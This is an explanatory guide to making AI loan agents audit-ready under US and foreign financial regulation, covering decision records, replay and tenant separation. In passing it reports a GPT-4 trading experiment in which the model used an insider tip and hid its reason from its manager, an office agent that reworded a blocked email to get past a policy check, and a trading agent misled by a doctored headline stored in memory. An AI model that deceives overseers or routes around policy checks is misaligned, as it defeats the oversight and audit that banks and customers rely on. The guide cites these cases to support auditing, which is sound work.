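# Audit-ready AI agents in regulated industries: tracing reasons, reconstructing decisions and separating tenants

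## What an audit-ready AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps by calling tools, such as databases, calculators or payment systems. A chatbot answers a question with text, while an agent that receives a loan application can fetch the applicant's credit report, work out how much of the applicant's income goes to debts, compare the result with the lender's rules and send a refusal letter. A companion report to the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities, defines agents as systems that "autonomously plan and act to accomplish complex goals" (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It breaks that ability down into perception, planning, memory and execution.

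Banks, insurers and healthcare providers now let agents make decisions about people and firms, or prepare those decisions for an employee to sign. Many of these decisions are regulated, meaning the law requires whoever makes them to justify them, record them or submit them to examination. An agent is audit-ready when an outsider can establish from records, months or years later, what it decided, on what grounds and under whose authority, without relying on the agent's own account.

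In the United States, loan refusals are regulated by Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) with official commentary, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the outcome. A refusal must normally be in writing and either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The lender must give the principal reasons, and these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or missed a qualifying score.

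The notice need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But a reason that is true of the applicant still fails the rule if the lender did not use it. This requirement is the hard part for an agent, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any outcome.

### The worked example

In this invented case, a vendor (a company that runs one agent service for several client organisations) operates a single loan agent for Banks A, B and C. On 12 March 2025 the agent refuses an applicant at Bank A. The applicant earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,800 a month on debts, a ratio of 45%. The limit is 43%, or $1,720 at this income, so the applicant is $80 a month over. The agent also cites a short credit history. In November 2026 a bank examiner opens the file and asks why the bank refused.

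Anyone who has the two dollar figures and the limit can recompute the debt ratio and check it against the limit. The examiner will still want to know where the $1,800 came from, whether it included a loan the applicant had already paid off, and whether 43% was the limit in force at Bank A on that day. The credit history is harder to check because "short" doesn't specify a number of months. Unless the record shows how many months of history the agent found and what Bank A counted as short, the examiner cannot tell whether the agent based the remark on a rule, on a scoring model's output or on neither.

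It also matters which reason led to the decision. Some lenders score an application first and then have a person assess it. The CFPB commentary requires these lenders to take the stated reasons from the stage that the applicant failed. If Bank A refused the application because of the debt ratio alone, the credit history may not belong in the letter as a principal reason, even if it is accurate.

Bank A cannot reply that the matter is too old. The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires a lender to keep the application, the other recorded information used to evaluate it, the notice and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying a consumer of its decision. If Bank A sent its notice on the day of the refusal, it must keep these records until 12 April 2027. By November 2026, though, the vendor may well have replaced the model and rewritten its instructions, and the applicant's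 credit report will have changed.

### Who asks, and for what

An internal auditor might ask about this refusal before the examiner does. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, calls internal audit the "third line of defense" in *Internal and External Audits* (2016), a handbook for its examiners. The first line is the business units that take risks, and the second is the risk managers who oversee them. Internal audit has to be independent of both. It tests whether the bank's policies and controls are adequate, whether staff follow them and whether the bank complies with the law. The debt limit is one of those controls, so an auditor is less interested in this applicant than in whether the agent applies the limit every time and whether the bank can produce evidence of that for any cases the auditor selects.

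A supervisory examination comes from outside the bank. In every supervisory cycle, OCC examiners assess the bank's audit function and check some of its work themselves. If they have serious doubts about it, they examine other areas more closely. They have also begun to ask about AI directly. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks about AI governance, vendor risk and kill switches.

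Fair-lending examiners look for discrimination by comparing applicants with one another. *How to Prepare for a Fair Lending Examination*, from the professional services firm CLA, describes how examiners compare refused applicants from a protected group with approved applicants from a control group on income, debt, loan amount and underwriting criteria. They pick out the marginal applicants, who were neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified. An applicant two percentage points over a limit could easily be one of them. If Bank A approved someone else at 45% in the same month, the two files have to show what was different. This is possible only if the agent recorded both decisions in the same form.

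A customer complaint concerns one case and usually one fact. If Bank A's notice mentioned only the right to reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask for them, and the bank must then answer within 30 days. If the applicant alleges in writing that the bank broke the rule, the bank must keep that document too. The applicant needs a short, correct answer rather than a log of tool calls, and it should be clear enough for them to notice that the $1,800 includes a car loan paid off in January.

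### Accountability, auditability and auditing

People often use these three words interchangeably. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, separate them as follows:

- **Accountability** is the aim: being able to establish whether the system kept to its policies and, if it did not, who or what was responsible.
- **Auditability** belongs to the system itself, which has to create reliable evidence, keep it and let an auditor see it.
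- **Auditing** is the work of going through that evidence to piece together what the system did, compare it with policy and decide who answers for any breach.

Engineers build auditability before the agent makes its first decision, because auditing comes afterwards and an auditor cannot recover evidence that nobody captured.

Nian and colleagues illustrate this with an office agent that reads customer records and sends an email on an employee's behalf. A day later, the recipient complains that the email contained details that should have stayed private. The log shows only the database query and the sent email. It omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, the agent reworded it, and a person approved the second attempt. From these two entries, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent sent the email without being blocked or got around the policy on a retry.

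One proposed definition writes the verdict of a sound audit as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is the finding that the action complied with or violated a stated policy, r is the person or component responsible, and σ is the guarantee that nobody has altered the record. Under this definition, a verdict missing any of these is incomplete or untrustworthy.

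Their most useful point for a builder concerns ν. If a field needed to check a machine-checkable rule is missing from every step that could have supplied it, the outcome is undecidable rather than "comply" or "violate". Suppose Bank A allows the agent to refuse on the debt ratio only when the ratio exceeds the limit in force on the day. Checking this rule requires the income, the debt payments, the limit and the date from which that limit applied. If the vendor logs everything except the date, nobody can tell whether any of the agent's refusals complied with the rule, and logging more events of the same kind will not help. Nian and colleagues concede that the result is not deep. It also covers only rules precise enough for a machine to check, which excludes "short credit history" until the bank defines it with a number.

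### Why older record-keeping falls short

Banks kept records of computerised decisions long before agents existed. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of trading agents, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that existing record-keeping regimes rest on three assumptions. The first is that the logic behind a decision is written down and open to inspection. The second is that the system's state is the firm's own book, which staff reconcile daily. The third is that a validated version treats identical inputs identically until the firm deliberately changes it.

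If a lender types items from an application into a computer that decides mechanically on those items alone, the CFPB commentary on Regulation B lets the lender keep only the items it entered. This makes sense only if the program and those items are enough to recompute the decision, as they are for a traditional scorecard. A loan agent probably would not qualify, because it also uses a credit report and perhaps a policy document that it fetches itself. Even a full set of inputs would not determine its decision.

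A scorecard's logic is written in code, such as a line that compares 45 with 43. An agent's logic lies partly in its instructions and partly in the model's numerical weights, which nobody can read as rules. A reviewer instead gets a rationale, the reasons the agent states for its decision. Ren and colleagues treat a rationale as a claim to test. They cite an experiment in which the language model GPT-4, acting as a trader under pressure, received an insider tip, traded on it in most runs and usually hid the real reason from its manager. The experiment shows that a rationale can be false, but it used an older model in a staged scenario, so it can't be used to estimate how often a loan agent's rationale would be false.

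A log of tool calls does not record an agent's reasons either. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes two possible runs of an agent that diagnoses database faults, both with identical recorded calls. In one run the agent checks a component because the component is next on its list, and in the other because it has recognised an error code.

An audit-ready agent has a known state, including any memories it keeps from one session to the next. The firm's books don't record these memories. Ren and colleagues follow a fictional trading agent that reads a doctored headline about the chipmaker Nvidia on Day 1 and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It buys shares on Day 3 and again on Day 5, and a loss on Day 9 starts a review. The order records show both purchases but not the belief behind them. Similarly, a loan agent with a memory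 could let an impression from earlier applicants influence a refusal, and the application file would look normal.

*Stable behaviour.* The same agent can act differently on the same inputs, and vendors update the models they host, so a bank may be running a different version from the one it validated. An agent's actions can vary even when its decision stays the same. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) recorded an agent that reached the same decision in all three runs of one case but called the tool for escalating to a human in only one run. The US guidance on model risk issued in April 2026 does not cover agents.

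Ren and colleagues propose replacing the old assumptions with a test of whether a reviewer can reconstruct a decision from the records alone. The records must show the inputs, what the agent looked up, which tools it called, the output and whether a person intervened. When they coded the studies in their survey for five elements that such a reconstruction needs, no study recorded more than three. Their coding is provisional and covers research on trading agents, so a bank's production system could do better, though it would have no published model to copy.

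### Reading, replay and live rerun

Reconstruction means establishing from records what happened in a past decision, and it can be done in three ways. A reviewer can read the decision record, which is everything the bank and vendor retained about the decision, without running anything. A replay runs the agent again with the original inputs and the recorded tool results. A live rerun runs it with current tools and data. Vispute and Kadam's design includes all three, under the names narrate, mock and live. They use mock mode mainly to try a newer model on old cases, whereas someone reconstructing a decision would keep the original model if the vendor still has it. For the refusal of 12 March 2025, the record contains the 45%, the 43% and the stated reasons. A replay gives the agent the March 2025 credit report and tests whether it refuses again. A live rerun fetches a report from November 2026,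 when the applicant may have 20 more months of credit history and different debts, so an approval would not show whether the refusal was justified. Khatchadourian points out that during a replay the agent may make a call it did not make originally, so the experimenter needs a rule for calls that have no recorded result. Only the record is evidence of what happened in March 2025, because a replay shows how the agent tends to behave under the same conditions.

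### Tenants

Banks A, B and C are tenants, client organisations that share one agent service. Vendors put clients on a shared system mostly because one installation costs less to run, repair and test than three. An improvement also reaches every client at once. The tenants may share the model, servers, database, document index and sometimes the agent's memory. Keeping them separate then depends largely on software that labels each item with its owner and checks the label whenever the agent requests something.

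A fault in that software can bring one bank's data or authority into another bank's case, even without an attacker. Nian and colleagues note that when one agent serves several users through a shared store, it can apply one user's material to another. In the invented case, the agent might have taken the $1,800 figure from a Bank B customer with the same name, or judged the credit history by Bank C's threshold, and the refusal letter would have had the same wording.

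Sharing also makes it harder for Bank A to answer the examiner. As the lender, Bank A must give accurate reasons, but the vendor holds much of the evidence. Bank A must also show that nothing from Banks B and C entered the decision, although it has no right to look through their files.

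## Establish what regulators and industry guidance ask for

Nobody publishes a single list of what an audit-ready agent must record, so a builder has to assemble one from laws, supervisory guidance and industry guidance, which differ greatly in legal force. A bank that breaks the law can face penalties and lawsuits. Supervisory guidance describes what examiners look for or regard as good practice, and often states that it is not meant to create duties. Industry guidance binds nobody until a bank adopts it as policy or writes it into a contract, after which internal auditors will test whether staff follow it.

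Each entry in the list should give the issuing body, the firms covered, the date the text starts to apply, whether it covers agents, and the operative verb, since "must", "should" and "may" create different obligations. It should also describe the evidence that would satisfy an examiner. For Bank A, the entry for Regulation B would show a binding duty on the lender, with no exception for decisions made by software. The evidence would be the refusal notice and records of the factors the agent used. Most other entries for a US bank are weaker.

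### US model-risk guidance leaves agents out

From 2011, large US banks managed their statistical models under guidance known as SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2011-12 at the OCC. On 17 April 2026, both agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2 and the OCC announced in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

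The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. In the invented loan refusal, if Bank A's agent calls a statistical credit-scoring model, the guidance covers that model. It does not cover the division of $1,800 by $4,000, because the agencies exclude simple arithmetic. It also does not cover a fixed program that compares 45% with the 43% limit, because that is deterministic software with no statistical theory behind it. The agent that calls these tools and writes the letter is excluded because it is generative and agentic. Bank A could therefore hold a complete validation file for its scoring model that contains no information about how the agent used the score.

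The guidance is mild even for the scoring model. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC's bulletin states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models and the model-risk booklet in its examiners' handbook. A compliance checklist that still cites SR 11-7 or either of those documents is out of date.

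American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must now resolve many of their concerns about agents themselves. That is a fair description of SR 26-2, but Bank A's duties under consumer and privacy law still apply to the agent. The agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Such a request collects comments and imposes no duties, but a builder should follow it for signs of later guidance.

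### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC addressed agents on 4 November 2026 in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, which it published with a framework for its examiners. A footnote defines "Super Intelligence", or SI, as the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The OCC took the term from an executive order published in October 2026. The name is misleading because it does not mean a system more capable than people. One of the OCC's examples is "a simple rules-based agent".

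The framework explicitly covers credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. According to a footnote, the model-risk principles in SR 26-2 apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, while the framework is "more applicable" to generative and agentic AI. Together, the two documents give examiners a basis for reviewing each statistical or AI component of the loan refusal.

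Neither document gives the bank a new duty. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework contains no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners are to look at what SI adds to existing categories of risk, such as credit, compliance and operational risk, rather than treat it as a separate category. In *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the law firm Morrison & Foerster, which advises banks on such matters, nevertheless finds the framework useful as a guide to what examiners may consider. A builder can also use it to anticipate examiners' questions.

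#### How much control an agent needs

The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a use by those consequences, how much it lets the agent do on its own and how closely people oversee the agent. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple agent that can start transactions may present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

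Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including whether the decision can be reversed, how sensitive the data is, how far the bank can explain the outcome and how many other systems depend on it. Bank A's agent is a serious case by these measures because it uses credit data, affects whether a person gets a loan and sends the refusal itself. The bank could reconsider the application later, but by then the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere on worse terms. If an employee had to approve each refusal before it went out, the bank would be handing over less agency and might be justified in using lighter controls for the same model.

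The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human involvement. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. With a human *on* the loop, a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. In-the-loop review produces an approval for each case, which the bank can keep with the decision. On-the-loop monitoring may leave no record in an individual applicant's file, so the bank would have to show who was monitoring the system on 12 March 2025, what that person could see and whether they could have stopped the letter.

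The framework also contains an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers, so Bank A can keep its own tiers, but it should be able to explain why it put the loan agent in a given tier.

#### What the framework implies for records

The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The assurance pillar concerns evidence that controls continue to work, and it includes documentation and auditability, testing, vendor risk and internal audit. Section 2.14, on documentation and auditability, fits on one page. That is too short to specify logging in detail, so a builder still has to decide which fields to store.

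Other components are more help with this than their titles suggest. Under "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use", according to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document the following before deployment and after any material change:

- what the agent is for, and what it is not for
- who or what may invoke it
- which data and systems it may reach
- which actions it could take
- when a person must review its work or suspend it

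For the loan agent, Bank A might write that only its own application system may start a case, that the agent may read only Bank A's applications and the credit reports ordered for them, and that the agent may refuse an applicant based on the debt ratio but may not change the limit. It might also require an employee to review any applicant within three percentage points of the limit. An auditor could then check the refusal against a written rule. The applicant was two points over the limit, so sending the letter without review would be a violation. The auditor could establish this without judging whether the refusal was sensible. This works only if Bank A keeps the version of the document in force on the day of the refusal, for the same reason it must keep the date of the 43% limit.

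As the OCC uses the term, data governance includes lineage, meaning where data came from and what happened to it on the way. It also covers data that the system creates, such as prompts, outputs, logs and embeddings (lists of numbers that a search system uses to compare texts). A vendor that keeps the credit report but discards the prompt containing it would have a gap in its data governance. Lineage would help the examiner find where the $1,800 came from, but it would not show which of the two stated reasons led to the refusal.

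In the framework, the OCC also treats non-determinism, or variation between runs, as a condition to manage. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its validation to how non-deterministic the agent is, how often it changes and how much it relies on models that a third party updates. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. This matters for a lender because an agent that performs very well on average can still mix up two applicants.

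#### How far examiners will press

Examiners have started to ask about AI routinely, as the previous section described. But in August 2026 the OCC and FDIC narrowed the grounds on which they issue supervisory warnings and bring enforcement actions. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the new standards focus on material financial risks "rather than process and documentation concerns".

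Keeping thin records for a loan agent is still risky, even though an incomplete log may now be a weaker ground for a warning when nothing else is wrong. Regulation B requires Bank A to give accurate reasons regardless of an examiner's priorities, and without the record the bank may be unable to show that it complied. The applicant can also complain or sue, whatever the OCC decides to examine.

### State supervisors have their own playbook

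Many US banks answer to both a state and a federal supervisor. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. It covers generative AI too, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). By mid-November, state supervisors were making AI oversight part of routine supervision for both banks and non-bank lenders, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

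When the playbook appeared, seven weeks before the OCC's framework, federal agencies had spent the year "putting agentic AI outside their guidance", according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). State attorneys general were urging Congress to do the opposite. The OCC has since filled part of the gap in guidance for its own examiners.

State supervision complicates the list for the vendor in the worked example. If Bank A has a national charter and Bank B a state charter, examiners with different question sets may inspect the same loan agent. It would be simpler for the vendor to keep one decision record detailed enough for both, and map each examiner's questions to its fields, than to prepare separate evidence packages. The playbook's list of documents is the natural place to start, because a document request is easier to turn into a test than a general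 principle such as transparency.

### Securities firms and banks outside the United States

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, comes closer than the federal banking agencies to describing a log. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain. It suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions, monitor its access to systems and data, and keep a human in the loop. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used and when. The report creates no new legal duties, but the version record would still be valuable to Bank A because the vendor may have changed models after the refusal.

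In Canada, Guideline E-23 from the banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. A vendor with Canadian clients therefore cannot rely on the US exclusion. It should expect those clients to ask for an inventory entry, a risk rating and documentation covering the agent from design to withdrawal.

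In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it would rely on its existing rules rather than write separate ones for AI. Those rules include a duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and they hold named senior managers responsible for their areas. They give little guidance on which fields to log, but they mean that the responsible manager at a British lender will want to be able to explain what the agent did.

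In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI, which recommends limiting the tools and data an agent can reach and choosing the points at which a person must approve an action. The country's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, followed in July with a framework called SAFR, which sets governance checkpoints for agents' actions, according to the banking software company Backbase. A checkpoint is useful for an audit only if the record shows that the agent stopped, what it asked to do and who let it continue.

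### Insurance, healthcare and medicines

US states regulate insurance, and their supervisors coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC has written an evaluation tool with four optional exhibits that a regulator can ask an insurer to complete. Exhibit A measures how much the company uses AI, and Exhibit B covers governance, as either a narrative or a checklist. Exhibit C covers the details of high-risk systems, and Exhibit D covers the data behind the models. Because the exhibits are meant to help a regulator decide whether to look further, they describe the company and its systems, and an insurer could complete all four without being able to explain why it refused a particular claim.

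States have been piloting the tool. According to draft minutes of the responsible working group's August 2026 meeting (NAIC, 2026), one participant credited the pilot's effectiveness to strong collaboration between states. Later revisions, listed in the NAIC's *Summary of Changes* (2026), define materiality and third parties. A company may now choose its own materiality threshold for answering Exhibit A if it discloses the threshold to regulators. This keeps trivial uses out of the return, but an insurer with a high threshold could also leave out a claims agent that handles small sums for many people, and a regulator would have to infer the omission from the threshold alone.

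Healthcare has binding law on both records and decisions. The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires the organisations it covers to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems holding electronic health information. That activity includes an agent reading patient files. The rule doesn't require a record of the agent's reasons, so a log of who opened which file could satisfy it without explaining a treatment refusal.

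California goes further for health insurance, where the law has required since January 2025 that a licensed clinician make any refusal based on medical necessity. Software may assist, but it must take account of the patient's own circumstances and be open to inspection by the regulator. An insurer would need evidence that the clinician made the decision, and a signature added seconds after the agent's recommendation would be weak evidence.

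The strictest text on repeatability comes from the manufacture of medicines. In July 2025 the European Commission consulted on a draft Annex 22 to its guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standard that drug factories must meet. The draft covers models whose parameters stay fixed during use and which give identical outputs for identical inputs. For critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it rules out models that keep learning or give probabilistic outputs. It also rules out generative AI and large language models by name, so even an agent with perfectly repeatable outputs would not qualify if it used one. In non-critical uses, a qualified person must ensure that the output is fit for purpose. The draft may change, so manufacturers should check the final annex before they design around these limits.

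### What industry guidance adds

Industry documents tend to be more specific than regulators' texts. The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), a body through which financial firms develop shared software and standards, publishes a catalogue of AI risks and controls. One control, *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, calls for firms to record all of an agent's actions, reasoning and decision factors in enough detail to meet regulatory requirements and support an investigation. FINOS classes it as a detective control, which helps people find out what went wrong, so it would not have stopped the letter to the applicant at Bank A.

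The control explicitly covers reasons as well as actions, so it is a better starting point for a loan agent than a general logging standard. Its weak point is the phrase "reasoning processes". A firm can store the text an agent writes while it works, but that text, like a rationale, is only a claim that needs testing. A builder who adopts the control should therefore list the written reasoning and the decision factors as separate requirements. The record supports a decision factor if it contains the relevant credit report, rule or score.

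Guidance can also be too long to be a good starting point. *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (Mushahwar and Rippe, 2026) describes a framework for the sector with 230 control objectives. Mushahwar and Rippe, lawyers at a firm that advises clients on this kind of compliance, argue that financial institutions have built up "governance debt" in the form of scattered information, fragmented identities and opaque model lifecycles. The diagnosis is plausible for a bank that records one customer under different identifiers in three systems, which could easily lead it to attach the wrong debts to an applicant. But a builder who starts with 230 objectives risks spending as much effort on the marginal ones as on the few that determine whether the bank can explain a refusal. It is safer to start with the binding duties and then check the longer list for omissions.

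Vendors make the case for reconstruction most directly. Unframe, which sells AI systems to companies, argues that an auditor needs a system to be reconstructible rather than interpretable. Documentation describes what a system should do, but only a record made at the time shows what it did for one customer at one moment. The argument is sound, though it also serves Unframe's commercial interest. It would be wrong if it implies that reasons don't matter, since Regulation B requires them and a log of tool calls does not record them.

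Openlayer, which sells tools for testing and monitoring AI, states in an article about SR 26-2 that agents "require" audit trails detailed enough to reconstruct every tool call and decision sequence. This may be good engineering, but SR 26-2 cannot be the source of the requirement because it excludes agents. Backbase says the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems become enforceable in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). These errors don't make the recommended controls worse, but they would embarrass a bank that copied them into its list as legal requirements.

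### What the sources have in common

Only FINOS explicitly asks for provenance of reasons, but Regulation B strongly implies it, because a lender cannot show that its stated reasons are the factors it considered unless it can connect the two. Reconstruction appears by name mainly in vendors' papers. Regulators more often ask for the records it requires, such as logs, versions, approvals and data lineage, which are of little use unless someone can link them for a single case.

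Tenant separation is the least explicit of the three requirements. The OCC's considerations on data, privacy and cybersecurity, as Morrison Foerster summarise them, cover the bank's own data and the agent's permissions but do not mention a vendor's other clients. They still imply separation, because if Bank A's agent may read only Bank A's files, any use of Bank B's data breaches permitted use. Rules on outsourcing and confidentiality reinforce the requirement.

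US banking guidance does not require an agent to produce the same result when rerun. SR 26-2 excludes agents, and the OCC's framework imposes no requirements and treats non-determinism as a reason to adapt validation. The draft Annex 22 comes closest to requiring identical results, by excluding language models from critical work. A loan agent's reasons must be accurate by law, but identical reruns are a design choice that may make an investigation easier.

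| Requirement | Binding law | Supervisory texts | Industry and voluntary texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written purpose and limits | – | OCC framework, directly | Singapore's agentic AI framework, directly |
| Human oversight | California law on health coverage refusals, directly | OCC framework and FINRA report, directly | Singapore's agentic AI framework, directly |
| Log of the agent's actions | HIPAA security rule, for systems holding health information | FINRA report, directly | FINOS and Openlayer, directly |
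| Provenance of reasons | Regulation B, by implication | OCC framework, by implication, through data lineage | FINOS, directly |
| Reconstruction of one decision | Regulation B, by implication | FINRA report, by implication, through logs and model versions | Unframe and Openlayer, directly |
| Tenant separation | Privacy law, by implication | OCC framework, by implication, through permitted data and systems | Backbase, by implication, in listing "data boundaries" as an examination topic |
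| Identical result on a rerun | Regulation B requires accurate reasons, not repeatable runs | Draft Annex 22, for critical uses in medicines manufacture | Unframe asks for a record made at the time instead |

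## Decide what to record about each decision

Regulators mostly describe the records they want in general terms, so the bank and its vendor have to choose the fields themselves. This is easier if they start from the questions an examiner, auditor or applicant may ask and work back to the data needed to answer each one. Researchers and standards groups have published several lists of fields, but each leaves out something Bank A would need.

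### The fields

For each input, the record should give the source, the time the agent received it and the date it was true. Suppose the agent fetched the applicant's credit report on 12 March 2025, and the report listed a car loan of $310 a month in an entry dated 31 December. If the applicant paid off that loan in January, the true debts in March were $1,490 a month, or 37.25% of income, which is well under the limit. A reviewer who had only the time of the fetch would assume the monthly total of $1,800 was current.

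An agent also looks up information, such as a passage in the bank's lending policy, and may read memories from earlier sessions. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, recommend logging every memory read and write while the agent runs. Ren and colleagues also propose linking the entries, so that a reviewer can trace a stored belief back to its source and forward to every decision that used it. They mark each link as observed, declared or inferred. If the agent's software logged that it inserted a policy passage into the prompt, the link is observed. If the agent merely claims to have used the passage, the link is declared, which is weaker evidence.

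Because vendors update the models they host, the record needs to include the model's exact version, the sampling settings (which control how random the output is) and the version of each tool's definition. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) adds identifiers for the controls around the model, such as the approval gate, so that an auditor can check whether the agent that ran was the one the bank documented. The vendor should also keep the complete text of every prompt, because a template alone would not contain the credit report that the software inserted.

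The arguments and results of a tool call matter as much as the tool's name. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows a database call but not the query or the data returned, so an auditor can't reconstruct what happened. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the seven minimum audit fields in a draft specification called AIMS include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient. Bank A's log could meet that minimum and show that the agent sent a letter, but not to whom.

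Before a call runs, a policy gate (an ordinary deterministic program) may check whether the bank's rules allow it. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system that logs, for each check, the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and a unique identifier. Recording every rule's result is better than recording only the first failure, because an auditor may later ask about a rule that nobody was worried about at the time. A sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) also includes a hash of the context, a short fingerprint computed from the data, which a reviewer can use to verify what the gate based its decision on.

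Refused and repeated calls need their own log entries. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, includes a reason code for each refusal and an identifier that links retries. The identifier is optional, but Bank A should make it compulsory. Even then, if a log shows no retries, there may have been none or the software may have failed to record them. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase of a run, though they regard the problem as open.

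An approval entry should record who gave the approval, when, and exactly what they saw. If the agent rewrites a letter after an employee has approved it, the approval doesn't cover the new version. The sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* therefore records how many times the agent has changed its plan since the user approved it. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) makes each human checkpoint an explicit part of the application's design. The run pauses there until someone responds, which gives the developer a fixed place to record the response.

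The record should also show on whose authority the agent acted. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) points out that authority often passes from a person to one agent, then to another and then to a tool, but existing policy engines typically keep only the most recent caller. In a shared service, an entry that lists only "loan agent" as the caller would not show which bank's case the agent was working on.

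The record of the outcome should come from outside the agent where possible. In the fictional share purchase that Ren and colleagues follow, the broker's statement shows 2,800 shares while the agent's books show 3,000, because the last order was only partly filled. For a refusal letter, the outside record would be a receipt from the mail service.

### The record of the loan refusal

Suppose Bank A had adopted the rule that an employee must review any applicant within three percentage points of the debt limit. A complete record of the refusal might then look like this:

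| Field | Entry for 12 March 2025 | Produced by |
|---|---|---|
| Case and authority | Bank A's application system started the loan agent at 10:40 on an application completed on 5 March | Application system |
| Inputs | Income of $4,000 a month, from the application; debts of $1,800 a month and 14 months of credit history, from a credit report fetched at 10:41; the debts include a $310 car loan, entry dated 31 December 2024 | Applicant and credit bureau |
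| Context and memory | Lending policy version 7, section on debt ratios; no memory read or written | Agent software |
| Model and settings | Exact model version, sampling settings and tool definitions in use | Agent software |
| Prompts | Full text of every model call | Agent software |
| Tool calls | Fetch credit report (applicant's identifier), returned the report; divide (1,800 by 4,000), returned 45%; send letter (address and full text), attempted twice | Gateway |
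| Rule results | Policy version 7: debt limit of 43%, in force since 1 February 2025, exceeded; employee review missing at 10:43, present at 11:21; minimum credit history, no such rule | Policy gate |
| Retries and refusals | Letter blocked at 10:43 with the code "review missing"; allowed at 11:21 | Policy gate |
| Human approval | Named employee approved at 11:20 after seeing the debt calculation and this exact letter | Review system |
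| Stated reasons | Debt ratio above the limit; short credit history | Agent |
| Outcome | Letter accepted for delivery at 11:22 | Mail service |

Only the stated reasons rely on the agent's account, as in Ren and colleagues' example record for their trading agent. The other fields show two problems that nobody could find from the letter: the car loan entry was more than two months old, and Bank A had no rule about the minimum length of a credit history.

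### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

If the vendor's log had every field in the table except those that show the employee's review, an auditor could not check whether the review rule was followed. A letter sent after a careful review and a letter sent without one would leave identical entries.

Nian and colleagues prove the general result in a few lines. Let *F* be the set of fields that a rule requires, and let *S* be the steps in a run that could supply them. For the review rule, *F* contains the debt ratio, the limit, the time of the letter, the reviewer and the time of the review. *S* includes the approval step and the sending of the letter, so either can supply the reviewer's name. The auditor can decide the rule only if the steps in *S* together record every field in *F*. If a required field is absent from every step, the rule is undecidable, written ⊥.

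The result is slightly too pessimistic if taken literally. An applicant with a debt ratio of 60% needs no review under Bank A's rule, so an auditor can clear that refusal without the missing field. Without that field, the auditor still can't judge refusals with debt ratios between 43% and 46%, the marginal cases that fair-lending examiners look for.

The bank might later find an email in which the employee approved the letter. But if no trace of the approval survives, no analysis can recover it.

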